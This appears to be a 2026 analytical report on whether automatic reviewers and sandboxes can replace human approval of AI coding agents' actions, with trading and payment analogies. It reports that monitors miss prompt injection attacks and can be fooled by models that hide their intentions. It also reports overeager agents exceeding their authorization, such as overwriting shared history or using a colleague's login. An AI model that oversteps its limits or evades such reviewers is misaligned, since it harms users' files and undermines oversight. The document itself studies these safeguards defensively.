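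The study is small, and it doesn't test whether people catch harm, because both options were reasonable and a participant lost nothing by taking the agent's advice. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Of the 50 participants who worked with the agent, 3 made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one. The agent may have helped, but those 11 were also less experienced on average, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

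Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) shows that people can think carefully about a problem without judging it independently of the AI. The experts in the study spent about an hour on the problem, and the paper presents the result as a question about human oversight. An agent that writes a plan also chooses which arguments the reviewer sees. If the agent has a mistaken preference, the reviewer may approve the mistake even after thinking about it seriously.

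### An empty check or a badly built one?

This evidence could mean that human approval was already stopping few harmful actions, so companies lose little by removing it. It could also mean that companies designed the approval step poorly and then used its failure to justify removing it.

The experiment gives good support to the first reading, at least for the prompts that Claude Code used to show. People missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, and auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers had refused. If these results carry over to real work, replacing the prompts with auto mode would let through about 4 percent of what people had been catching but stop many more commands that they missed. This supports replacing the person with a good automatic reviewer, but not removing the prompts without a replacement.

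Testers may have differed widely in how often they read prompts. If 13.6 percent of them read every prompt and the rest read none, the result would be the same as if everyone read about one prompt in seven. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show which happened. Anthropic conceded in March that for people who do read every prompt, auto mode was "arguably a regression", since it would replace their judgment with software that sometimes makes mistakes. They would probably lose little on clearly dangerous commands, but they could lose more when only the user knows that a file is important.

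The second reading is based on how the old prompts worked. According to Anthropic, they could require people to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The rare dangerous request appeared among many harmless ones, usually while people were in the middle of other work. OpenAI's sandbox had shown that a coding agent could avoid most of those requests and still ask a person about the rest. Anthropic then compared its new reviewer with people answering the old kind of prompt, not with people using a better check.

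Wang and colleagues argue that agent security needs human involvement, but that this involvement is badly designed. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what a user wants, and no model, however capable, can recover information that the user never gave it. A person can supply that information by approving an action or setting a limit.

That argument is strongest for choices that depend on private knowledge, such as whether an old folder still matters to someone. It is much weaker for commands that would be dangerous in almost any project, because a reviewer can recognize those without special knowledge of the user. Wang and colleagues also found that none of the 21 products they examined relied on software alone to judge a user's intent, which they took as a sign of hard-won experience. Anthropic has since made an automatic reviewer the default, which weakens that argument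 too.

There is no good evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI made approval prompts bad on purpose. Asking before every action is the obvious cautious choice for a new product, and people only learn how tiresome it is by using it. A more serious criticism is that, after seeing the prompts fail, Anthropic tested the software alternative it wanted to sell more thoroughly than ways to help the person approving actions. Even if this criticism is fair, a better human check might still have caught fewer dangerous commands than the software.

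The two readings therefore agree about the old prompts but disagree about what a better check would achieve. Researchers could settle much of this by repeating Anthropic's test with several versions of the approval step, including harmless commands so that nobody could do well just by refusing everything. They would need about 130 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 14 to 28 percent, so 1,053 testers would be enough for seven versions. The first reading would look right if people caught about one dangerous command in seven with every version, and the second would if a better design raised that to more than half.

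### Checks that might work better

The simplest change would be to ask for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which would do serious harm. If it asks about all of them, one prompt in 1,000 matters. If it asks only about the eight that it can't undo, and the harmful one is among them, one prompt in eight matters, which gives a person a good reason to read each one.

This seems close to what developers want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But fewer prompts alone may not be enough, since the testers missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may already have been in the habit of clicking "approve" at work, in which case a short experiment would understate the benefit of asking less often.

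Lists of forbidden commands are a poor way to pick out those eight, because an agent can delete a file in many ways. Zhong and colleagues suggest enforcing the limits in the file system, the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files. It handles every deletion, whatever command caused it.

Their prototype, YoloFS, also changes when the user reviews the agent's work. The agent can edit and delete files freely, but its changes stay in a separate holding area. At the end, the user sees which files would be added, changed, renamed or deleted, and only the user can make the changes permanent. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret file, so the system asks the user about that particular file before the agent can open it.

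Zhong and colleagues tried the prototype on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the agent mistook the harmful changes for part of the job, but the changes were still in the holding area, where a person could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer.

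These results are promising for the software, but it leaves the hardest cases to the person. A tired user could approve a long list of changed files as carelessly as a command. The holding area also can't take back an email or a payment. Still, it gives the person something concrete to check, and there is some evidence that this helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. These developers may simply be more careful people. Wu and colleagues list as an open question whether previews lead to better decisions or only to more confidence.

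Plan approval could work alongside these changes, with users deciding on the approach before the agent starts and on the results before they take effect. To reduce the agent's influence on the first decision, the product could ask users what they want before showing them the agent's recommendation. This probably wouldn't be enough, because some of the experts changed their minds even after taking a position. A plan that lists alternatives and their likely consequences, as Karnofsky's definition of a tool required, would at least let users compare their options.

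None of these designs guarantees that reviewers are paying attention, but a company can test that directly. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose occasionally planting wrong actions among the approval requests. The software would block any that a reviewer approved, so the test would do no damage, and the company would learn what share its reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment ran a similar test once per person, while this one would run continually on the company's own staff during their ordinary work.

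If reviewers catch around 14 percent of planted harmful actions, it takes about 46 of them to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At one planted action per person each week, measuring one reviewer's rate would take most of a year, but measuring the average for a team of 50 would take a week. Planted actions might also improve attention, because reviewers would have a reason to expect trouble and would find out quickly when they missed it. The company would have to vary the planted actions, or people would learn to recognize them and go on approving everything else.

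Under Hsu and colleagues' draft standard, a company can claim that people approve an agent's important actions only if its records show real review, with reviewers taking time and sometimes editing or rejecting what the agent proposes. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the company must describe the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help when needed, regardless of its settings. A bank that wanted to keep the safer label would have a commercial reason to make its prompts worth reading.

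## Can an automatic reviewer replace the human's approval?

An automatic reviewer can replace most human approvals of single commands, because it catches far more of the obviously dangerous ones than people do. It is much less reliable when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent is allowed to do, or when a harmless-looking command runs harmful code.

### From proposal to refusal

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, running in auto mode, to repair a failing test. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit one without a review, because reading changes nothing and the user can restore the earlier version of a project file from version control. If the agent then proposes a shell command for which the user has written a narrow rule, that rule determines whether the command runs. A separate model reviews any action the rules don't settle. Anthropic made auto mode ignore very broad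 rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip this review.

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, this model first gives a one-word answer, under instructions to block the command if in doubt. Most commands pass at once. If the answer is to block, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. It checks the command against more than twenty rules, including rules on destroying data, sending it to outsiders, weakening security and skipping checks on shared systems. It also checks what the user authorized, and a question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a change.

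When the reviewer blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method rather than work around the refusal, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After repeated refusals, Claude Code asks the user. It originally ended unattended sessions at that point, but by November, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it refused the action and let the agent keep working. Claude Code also refuses an action if the reviewer returns no verdict.

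In OpenAI's Codex, a second agent reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to download something. If it refuses an action, the user can approve one retry, but the agent reviews the retry too and can refuse it again.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer judges | Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
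| How it decides | A quick answer, then reasoning if that answer is to block | One reviewing agent, which can look up missing facts |
| Does it read the agent's messages? | No | Yes, but not the agent's private reasoning |
| Does it read the results of earlier commands? | No | Yes |
| Repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Interrupts the agent after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

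The companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer reads. Anthropic hides the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and hides command results because attackers can plant instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. Codex's reviewer gets more context, but that includes more text that someone may have written to mislead it.

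### What the companies measured

For its March tests, Anthropic took 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones, or about 40. Anthropic also collected 52 real overeager actions by Claude that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewer missed 17 percent of those, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the reviewer missed 5.7 percent.

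The quick first answer on its own missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, about 21 times as many as the full process. Anthropic chose the full process, which misses more overeager actions but interrupts users far less. Commercial pressure would favor that choice, though it may well be the right one for a product whose users would otherwise turn every check off.

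In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but each version's drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

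Trębacz and colleagues tested Codex's reviewer mostly on artificial cases. It caught 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of three serious kinds of prompt injection attack. It caught 90.2 percent of prompt injection attacks of all kinds, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. On real requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, the reviewer agreed 99.1 percent of the time. The other 0.9 percent aren't necessarily false alarms, because people sometimes approve harmful actions.

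The miss rates of 9.7 percent for Codex and 17 percent for Claude Code don't show that Codex's reviewer is better, because one company invented its test cases, the other collected real ones, and the two reviewers judge different actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes such company tests for covering a single agent on a closed set of cases that outsiders can't repeat on other products.

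### Harder tests from outside

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request had a clear goal but left open exactly what the agent should change, how widely, or at what risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. They report that auto mode let through 81 percent of these actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

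Part of this is because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without review, and these made up about 37 percent of the actions. But even among the 160 actions that the reviewer judged, it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Ji and his colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's because they tested a different kind of work. Their test concentrates on a weakness that Anthropic had already identified, so 70 percent overstates the miss rate in ordinary use. Nobody has published how often ordinary requests are this ambiguous, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April.

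Some of those changes followed a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that Anthropic hired to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about the project, such as whether the place code was being sent was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, but let through about 2 percent of the ones it had caught.

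Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate against Claude would probably be below 0.4 percent. But the attempts repeat 72 scenarios, so a more cautious limit would be about 4 percent.

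Anthropic's comparison barely tested Claude Code's reviewer, because only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models even with permission checks switched off. In Codex, the attack success rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with Auto-review. Its safeguards therefore stopped many attacks, though the sandbox may account for part of the drop. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

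Another outside test examined commands whose wording doesn't show what they do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking project tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With no approval step, 71.6 percent of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7 percent with auto mode. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 19.7 and 14.8 percent.

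These comparisons are imperfect because the unsupervised agent ran in different software, and the reviewer in auto mode was a small OpenAI model instead of the one Anthropic uses. The researchers then kept the agent and the reviewing model the same but changed what the reviewer could see. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no internet connection. The reviewer then reads a short report of the files that changed and the connections the command attempted, and Caper discards the results if the reviewer refuses. With Caper, harm from hidden dangers in Claude Code fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent, and harm in the varied tasks fell from 14.8 to 10 percent.

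A stricter reviewer couldn't have achieved the same result, because it would also have blocked harmless tasks. For each dangerous task, Wu, Chen and colleagues built a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When their own reviewer judged without seeing the effects, it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks. In their standard setup, adding the report of effects reduced that to 1 percent. Like YoloFS, Caper can't undo a sent email or a payment.

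### What the flagged sessions can tell us

The evidence closest to ordinary use is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

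Apart from users choosing their own mode, the way sessions were flagged could also have produced the gap. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions, and 24 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 380 manual sessions, 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions would be harmful. If they flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also get flagged, the share would be 2.4 percent, even though the two modes were equally harmful. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how many sessions took place in each mode and how many it flagged.

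### How many harmful actions get through?

If a company's agents send 100,000 actions a day to a reviewer and, as assumed before, one in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer receives 100 harmful actions a day.

| Reviewer and test | Miss rate | Harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the experiment with 1,053 testers | 86.4% | 86 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, on the same commands | 11% | 11 |
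| Claude Code's reviewer, on 52 real overeager actions | 17% | 17 |
| Codex's reviewer, on artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | 10 |
| Claude Code's reviewer, on deliberately ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 70 |

With the March figures for Claude Code, the reviewer would stop 83 harmful actions and let 17 through. It would also block about 400 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would prevent harm. If every refusal interrupted someone for 20 seconds, the interruptions would take almost three hours a day, which is why both products send refusals back to the agent first. But one in six is far better than one in 1,000, so a company that wanted to keep some human review could have people check the refused actions.

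A company could switch to a much better reviewer and still have as many accidents, because removing prompts is meant to let agents do more work. With a miss rate of 17 percent, an automatic reviewer lets through as many harmful actions as people would at the original volume once agents take about five times as many actions.

An agent that keeps trying is also more likely to get a harmful step past the reviewer. If an agent proposed the same harmful step three times in different forms, and the reviewer had an independent 17 percent chance of missing it each time, the chance of at least one miss would be 43 percent. The chances are probably not independent, but the example shows why both products limit repeated refusals, and why letting an unattended agent continue after the limit reduces protection.

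The most doubtful number is the rate of one harmful action in 1,000. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took real coding sessions and had another model continue them in the user's role, steering each toward a situation that might lead the agent to overstep. In 900 such tests of three models, overeager behavior appeared in 1 to 94 percent of cases, depending mostly on the situation. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was available, it used the colleague's in only 1 to 6 cases out of 100. The researchers chose situations likely to reveal overstepping, so these rates don't apply to ordinary actions. But a company that moves its agents to a new kind of task can't assume that the old rate still holds. If one action in 100 were harmful, the 17 daily misses would become 170.

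### Limits that the companies admit

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide fully reliable protection. Anthropic advises people to use auto mode where they trust the general direction of the task, and to keep reviewing sensitive operations themselves.

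OpenAI's researchers also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor. Anthropic claims slightly more for its reviewer, which ignores the agent's explanations and so can block a forbidden action even if the agent has concealed its motive. But it can't catch a model whose individual actions all look acceptable. To catch such a model, both companies recommend also monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts, though this helps only if the reasoning reveals the plan.

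A reviewer that depends on the user's instructions also fails when an attacker has tricked the user. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a prompt containing a hidden harmful request. Claude carried out the request in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) concludes that only limits on files and network access work in this situation, because the harmful instruction comes from the user.

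Users can set limits in conversation. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes even where its rules would allow them. But it rereads the conversation at each check, so it can lose the instruction if compaction removes that message, a problem Summer Yue also encountered. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a rule that denies the action.

### Reviewer or sandbox?

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about software and AI, objected to auto mode on the day it appeared. He doesn't trust AI-based protection against prompt injection, because a model can give different answers to the same input. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts their access to files and network connections.

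Anthropic argues against relying on sandboxes, saying they need a lot of maintenance and lose their isolation when a task needs the internet or the rest of the computer. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which a model-based reviewer cannot provide certainty but can take account of what the user wants.

The maintenance argument is weaker for ordinary work inside one project. When Anthropic introduced its own sandbox, it advertised that users could limit file and network access without managing a container (a separate isolated environment). Anthropic later reported that the sandbox had reduced approval prompts by 84 percent. The argument is stronger for an agent that needs a dozen outside services, since each connection is another exception to configure and another way data could leave.

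Fixed rules also can't express much of what people want from an agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security instructions in developers' CLAUDE.md files and estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6 percent of them. Human checks suggested that the true share was lower. An instruction such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission rules don't inspect but a model can at least try to judge.

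Sandboxes have failed too. Anthropic describes a case in which another of its products, Claude Cowork, let data out to a destination that the sandbox allowed. The well-established isolation software worked properly, and the fault was in a component that Anthropic had built. Sandboxes are more predictable than a reviewer, but they can't prevent harm done through something they permit. They also do little to protect valuable files that the agent needs to change.

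By August, Willison had accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed an attack on auto mode worked 80 percent of the time. Willison again concluded that people should run agents in a sandbox if an attacker might target them.

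He has the better argument about attackers. A 7 percent miss rate may be tolerable for accidental errors, but an attacker looks for what the reviewer misses and can exploit it repeatedly. But when the risk is an overeager agent deleting the wrong file in its own project, a reviewer or a recoverable copy helps more than confining the agent to that project.

The companies' advice has moved toward using both a sandbox and an automatic reviewer. Anthropic wrote in May that protection based on models will never be completely effective and can't be the only protection. In its current design, a sandboxed command has no internet access unless it lists the sites it needs, and the reviewer can then allow access to those sites for that command only. This removes some of the configuration work that Anthropic had complained about. OpenAI tells customers to improve the sandbox first if their reviewer receives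 too many routine requests. The remaining disagreement is largely about which protection people should get by default.

### The gap now belongs to software

Auto mode keeps a gap between planning and execution, but a person no longer decides most cases. People still write the rules, and the software can reserve some decisions for them. For example, auto mode by default blocks Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

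People are also spending less time on that approval. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the team's aim as the minimum human review time that doesn't increase reverted changes or incidents. This is a sensible way to save effort, but both measures can miss damage that builds up slowly, as they could at the company that He and colleagues studied.

When software makes the decision, the developer can also change what needs approval without users noticing. In March, auto mode blocked Claude from pushing changes directly to a project's main version, because this would bypass code review. By November, Anthropic allowed these pushes by default in the project where the user was working. The list of blocked actions had grown to more than 40, so the reviewer hadn't become more permissive overall. But users of auto mode have to read the documentation to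 learn that the rule changed, whereas someone approving each push by hand would have known about every one.

### If both models make the same mistake

A second check is most useful when its mistakes differ from the agent's. By default, a Claude model reviews Claude's actions, and OpenAI launched Auto-review with one of its own models reviewing Codex's. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), which used Claude models to judge reviews by other Claude models, acknowledges that language models can favor output like their own. Trębacz and colleagues argue that it helps to give the reviewer a separate, narrower job, because a main agent trying to finish its task can see an approval step as an obstacle.

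Some evidence suggests that the two models make similar mistakes. When a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR", Claude read too much into the request and overwrote shared history, and the reviewer then misread the request in the same way. This may partly explain why the reviewer missed 17 percent of real overeager actions but only 5.7 percent of artificial data leaks. Data leaks may also be easier to recognize.

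Mistakes shared by the agent and the reviewer would limit the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions. Eighty come from mistakes that the reviewer usually doesn't share, and it misses 5 percent of those, or 4. The other 20 come from mistakes that both models tend to make, and the reviewer misses 90 percent of those, or 18. In total, 22 get through. Now suppose a new agent proposes only 20 harmful actions of the first kind but still proposes 20 of the second. It proposes 60 percent fewer harmful actions overall, but at the same miss rates 19 still get through, only 14 percent fewer than before.

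Using a reviewer from another company might help with mistakes that come from similar training, but not if both models lack the same information. In the test of tools with hidden effects, the agent and the reviewer came from different companies, and most of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm until the reviewer could see what the command had done.

Companies that share an automatic reviewer also tend to fail on the same commands. If 1,000 companies each faced the same dangerous command and people caught 13.6 percent, about 136 companies would stop it, and some of them might warn the others. A shared reviewer with a much better average catch rate could miss that command at nearly all 1,000. Its developer could then correct it for everyone with one update, but only after somebody had noticed the damage. For irreversible actions, this is a good reason to keep a check that works differently,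 such as a sandbox or a person who knows what the files are for.

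## Where has a required human step survived competition?

A required human step has survived best where every competitor must include it and the delay is small relative to the stakes. In stock trading, people no longer approve individual orders, because a firm that waited for them would lose to faster ones. In Europe, customers still approve many online payments with a fingerprint or a code. US medicine falls in between. The law makes it easier to sell software that advises a doctor than software that makes the decision, but Utah has begun to let software renew some prescriptions.

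### Trading became too fast for people

Gwern uses high-frequency trading as an example of a market where anyone who waits for a human is at a disadvantage. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) explain why in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Investors can buy the same 500 large US companies through a futures contract in Chicago or a fund in New York. When one price moves, the other is out of date for an instant, and the first trader to act on the old price makes a nearly certain profit.

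Such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds by 2011. People need about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so they were too slow even in 2005. Budish and his colleagues found that competition raised the speed a firm needed to win these opportunities but didn't make them rarer or less profitable.

Firms that don't join the race for speed are still hurt by it. A market maker makes money by constantly offering to buy and sell, and it has to withdraw an old price before a faster firm trades against it. If a person had to approve each withdrawal, the market maker would lose money every time the price jumped. A ten-minute delay in clearing an inbox causes no comparable loss.

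Budish and colleagues blame the design of the market, which handles orders one at a time in the order they arrive. They propose collecting orders and matching them in auctions held, for example, every tenth of a second. Traders would then compete mainly on price, because a firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, or about 1 percent of the time.

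This would end a wasteful race between machines, but it wouldn't bring people back, since nobody can review an order in a tenth of a second. The deliberate delay at IEX, a US exchange that regulators approved in 2016, is also too short for human review. IEX holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second so that it can update its own prices before fast traders exploit them, while a human reaction takes nearly 600 times as long.

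### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, describes how this happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this function when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

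In July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router but missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function. When orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server, it started the old function, which kept trading because it could no longer detect that the orders were complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning them.

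People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. Soon after the opening, senior employees noticed a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool "relied entirely on human monitoring", didn't display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so the old function started there too.

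The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in less than a second. A connected limit could have stopped the router before anyone looked at a screen.

The SEC also thinks that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. At the $90 an hour assumed for a programmer, a half-hour check would have cost $45. By the break-even formula for human checks, it would have been worth doing even if it prevented such a loss only once in 10 million installations. Knight's failure is therefore a poor argument against human checks in general. A second person could have helped a great deal before the first trade, even though no one could have usefully checked each of the 4 million trades.

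### Limits before the trade

US regulators already required automated limits when Knight failed. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule, less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost.

The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker's controls have to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset limit, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer in a hurry can't switch them off.

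People choose the limits, receive immediate reports of completed trades and review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive has to certify the result, but no person has to approve individual orders. This resembles a sandbox whose limits are set by a person. The controls slow every broker by a similar amount, so a careful broker doesn't fall far behind.

Trading halts give people time to think. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. They halt trading again at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. Separate price bands can pause a single stock for five minutes. A trader loses nothing to rivals during a halt because the rivals have to wait too. Traders could therefore accept a pause more than 100,000 times as long as the 7-millisecond opportunities they had competed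 for, but only because the exchanges imposed it on everyone.

### A trader clicks through 711 warnings

An accident at Citigroup's London trading firm allows a comparison between a human check and an automated limit on the same order. On May 2, 2022, a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), the trader typed that figure into the field for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion.

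The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes the warning that followed. A single pop-up listed 711 alerts but showed only the first 18 without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without reading them, and did. Another pop-up then appeared for final confirmation of the trade.

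Hard blocks automatically stopped $248 billion of the basket. But they applied only to individual shares, with a limit of $2 billion each. No block applied to the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had one that did. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake before the trader noticed and canceled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it.

The approval step survived at Citigroup but did almost nothing. Like the old prompts in Claude Code, it buried a serious warning among hundreds of others. The automated limits worked only where someone had thought to set them. The trader caught the mistake before either monitoring team did. One of those teams received 284 alerts about oversized orders and didn't react.

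The FCA and the PRA fined the firm about £62 million in total. Both criticized the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value, and the PRA noted that it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls. They didn't ask for a second trader to approve each basket, although a one-minute check by a colleague would have been a small burden for a $444 billion order.

### European customers still approve payments

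Since September 2019, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has required banks to use strong customer authentication for most electronic payments, though regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020. Customers must prove who they are with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint.

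For an online purchase, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and the payee. If a criminal changes either one, the approval stops working. This is a better prompt than many that coding agents have used, because the customer sees the two facts that matter most and the bank's software enforces them.

The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in August 2024 that payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than other payments, especially for cards. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication requirement may not apply. The requirement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because international payments are riskier in other ways. Strong authentication also doesn't help much when a criminal talks a customer into approving the payment.

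Its effect on abandoned purchases is harder to establish. The fraud statistics that payment firms send to European regulators don't include customers who give up at the checkout. Many public estimates come from companies that sell ways to reduce abandonment, so they deserve some caution.

Even a small loss of customers to authentication would matter to a shop. Suppose a shop earns 20 cents on each euro of sales, and authentication prevents fraud worth 0.1 percent of sales, all of which the shop would otherwise bear. If the check drives away more than 0.5 percent of sales, or one customer in 200, the shop would do better to accept the fraud.

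When a rule requires the extra step at every shop, a customer who leaves to avoid it will usually meet it again at the next one. Some customers will still decide not to buy at all, but the shop loses far fewer sales to competitors. The United States has no equivalent requirement for online card payments, and shops there use the step much less. This is what one would expect if competition removes the step wherever the law allows it, though American shops and banks also differ from European ones in other ways.

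The EU has also eased the rule with exemptions. Customers can skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until they have made five in a row or spent €100 in total. They can also skip it for shops they have put on a list of trusted payees, and they need to approve a regular payment of a fixed amount only once.

Under one exemption, a payment firm that analyzes the risk of each card payment can skip authentication for those it considers safe, up to an amount that depends on the firm's fraud rate.

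| Largest card payment the firm may exempt | Fraud allowed per €1,000 of payments |
|---|---|
| €100 | €1.30 |
| €250 | €0.60 |
| €500 | €0.10 |

A firm that lets fraud rise loses the right to offer customers the faster checkout, so competition on convenience gives it a reason to improve its fraud detection. A similar rule might work for coding agents if a developer could drop an approval prompt only after showing a low enough miss rate for that kind of action. It would be harder to run, because banks learn about most fraud when customers complain, whereas some of an agent's mistakes may stay hidden for years.

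Banks also decide whether to accept the same payments with no person involved. Hsu and colleagues use card-fraud detection as their example of a system that acts without approval at the time. It accepts or declines a payment within milliseconds, but only under rules set in advance. In a single purchase, a person may take time to approve what to buy, and software may quickly decide whether the payment looks fraudulent.

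### Do shopping agents still ask before they buy?

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use websites on its own. It asked users to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, and it handed them control of the browser to enter passwords and card details. In OpenAI's tests, it asked for confirmation in about 92 percent of the cases where it should have. Because the model itself judged when to ask, it would have gone ahead without confirmation in the rest.

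Its successor, ChatGPT agent, also required users' permission before consequential actions when it launched in July 2025. Two months later, OpenAI let customers buy products inside ChatGPT, but they still had to confirm the order, delivery details and payment. No law required OpenAI to design a confirmation step for an AI agent, but confirming a single purchase takes little effort, and a customer who receives the wrong item will blame the company that ordered it.

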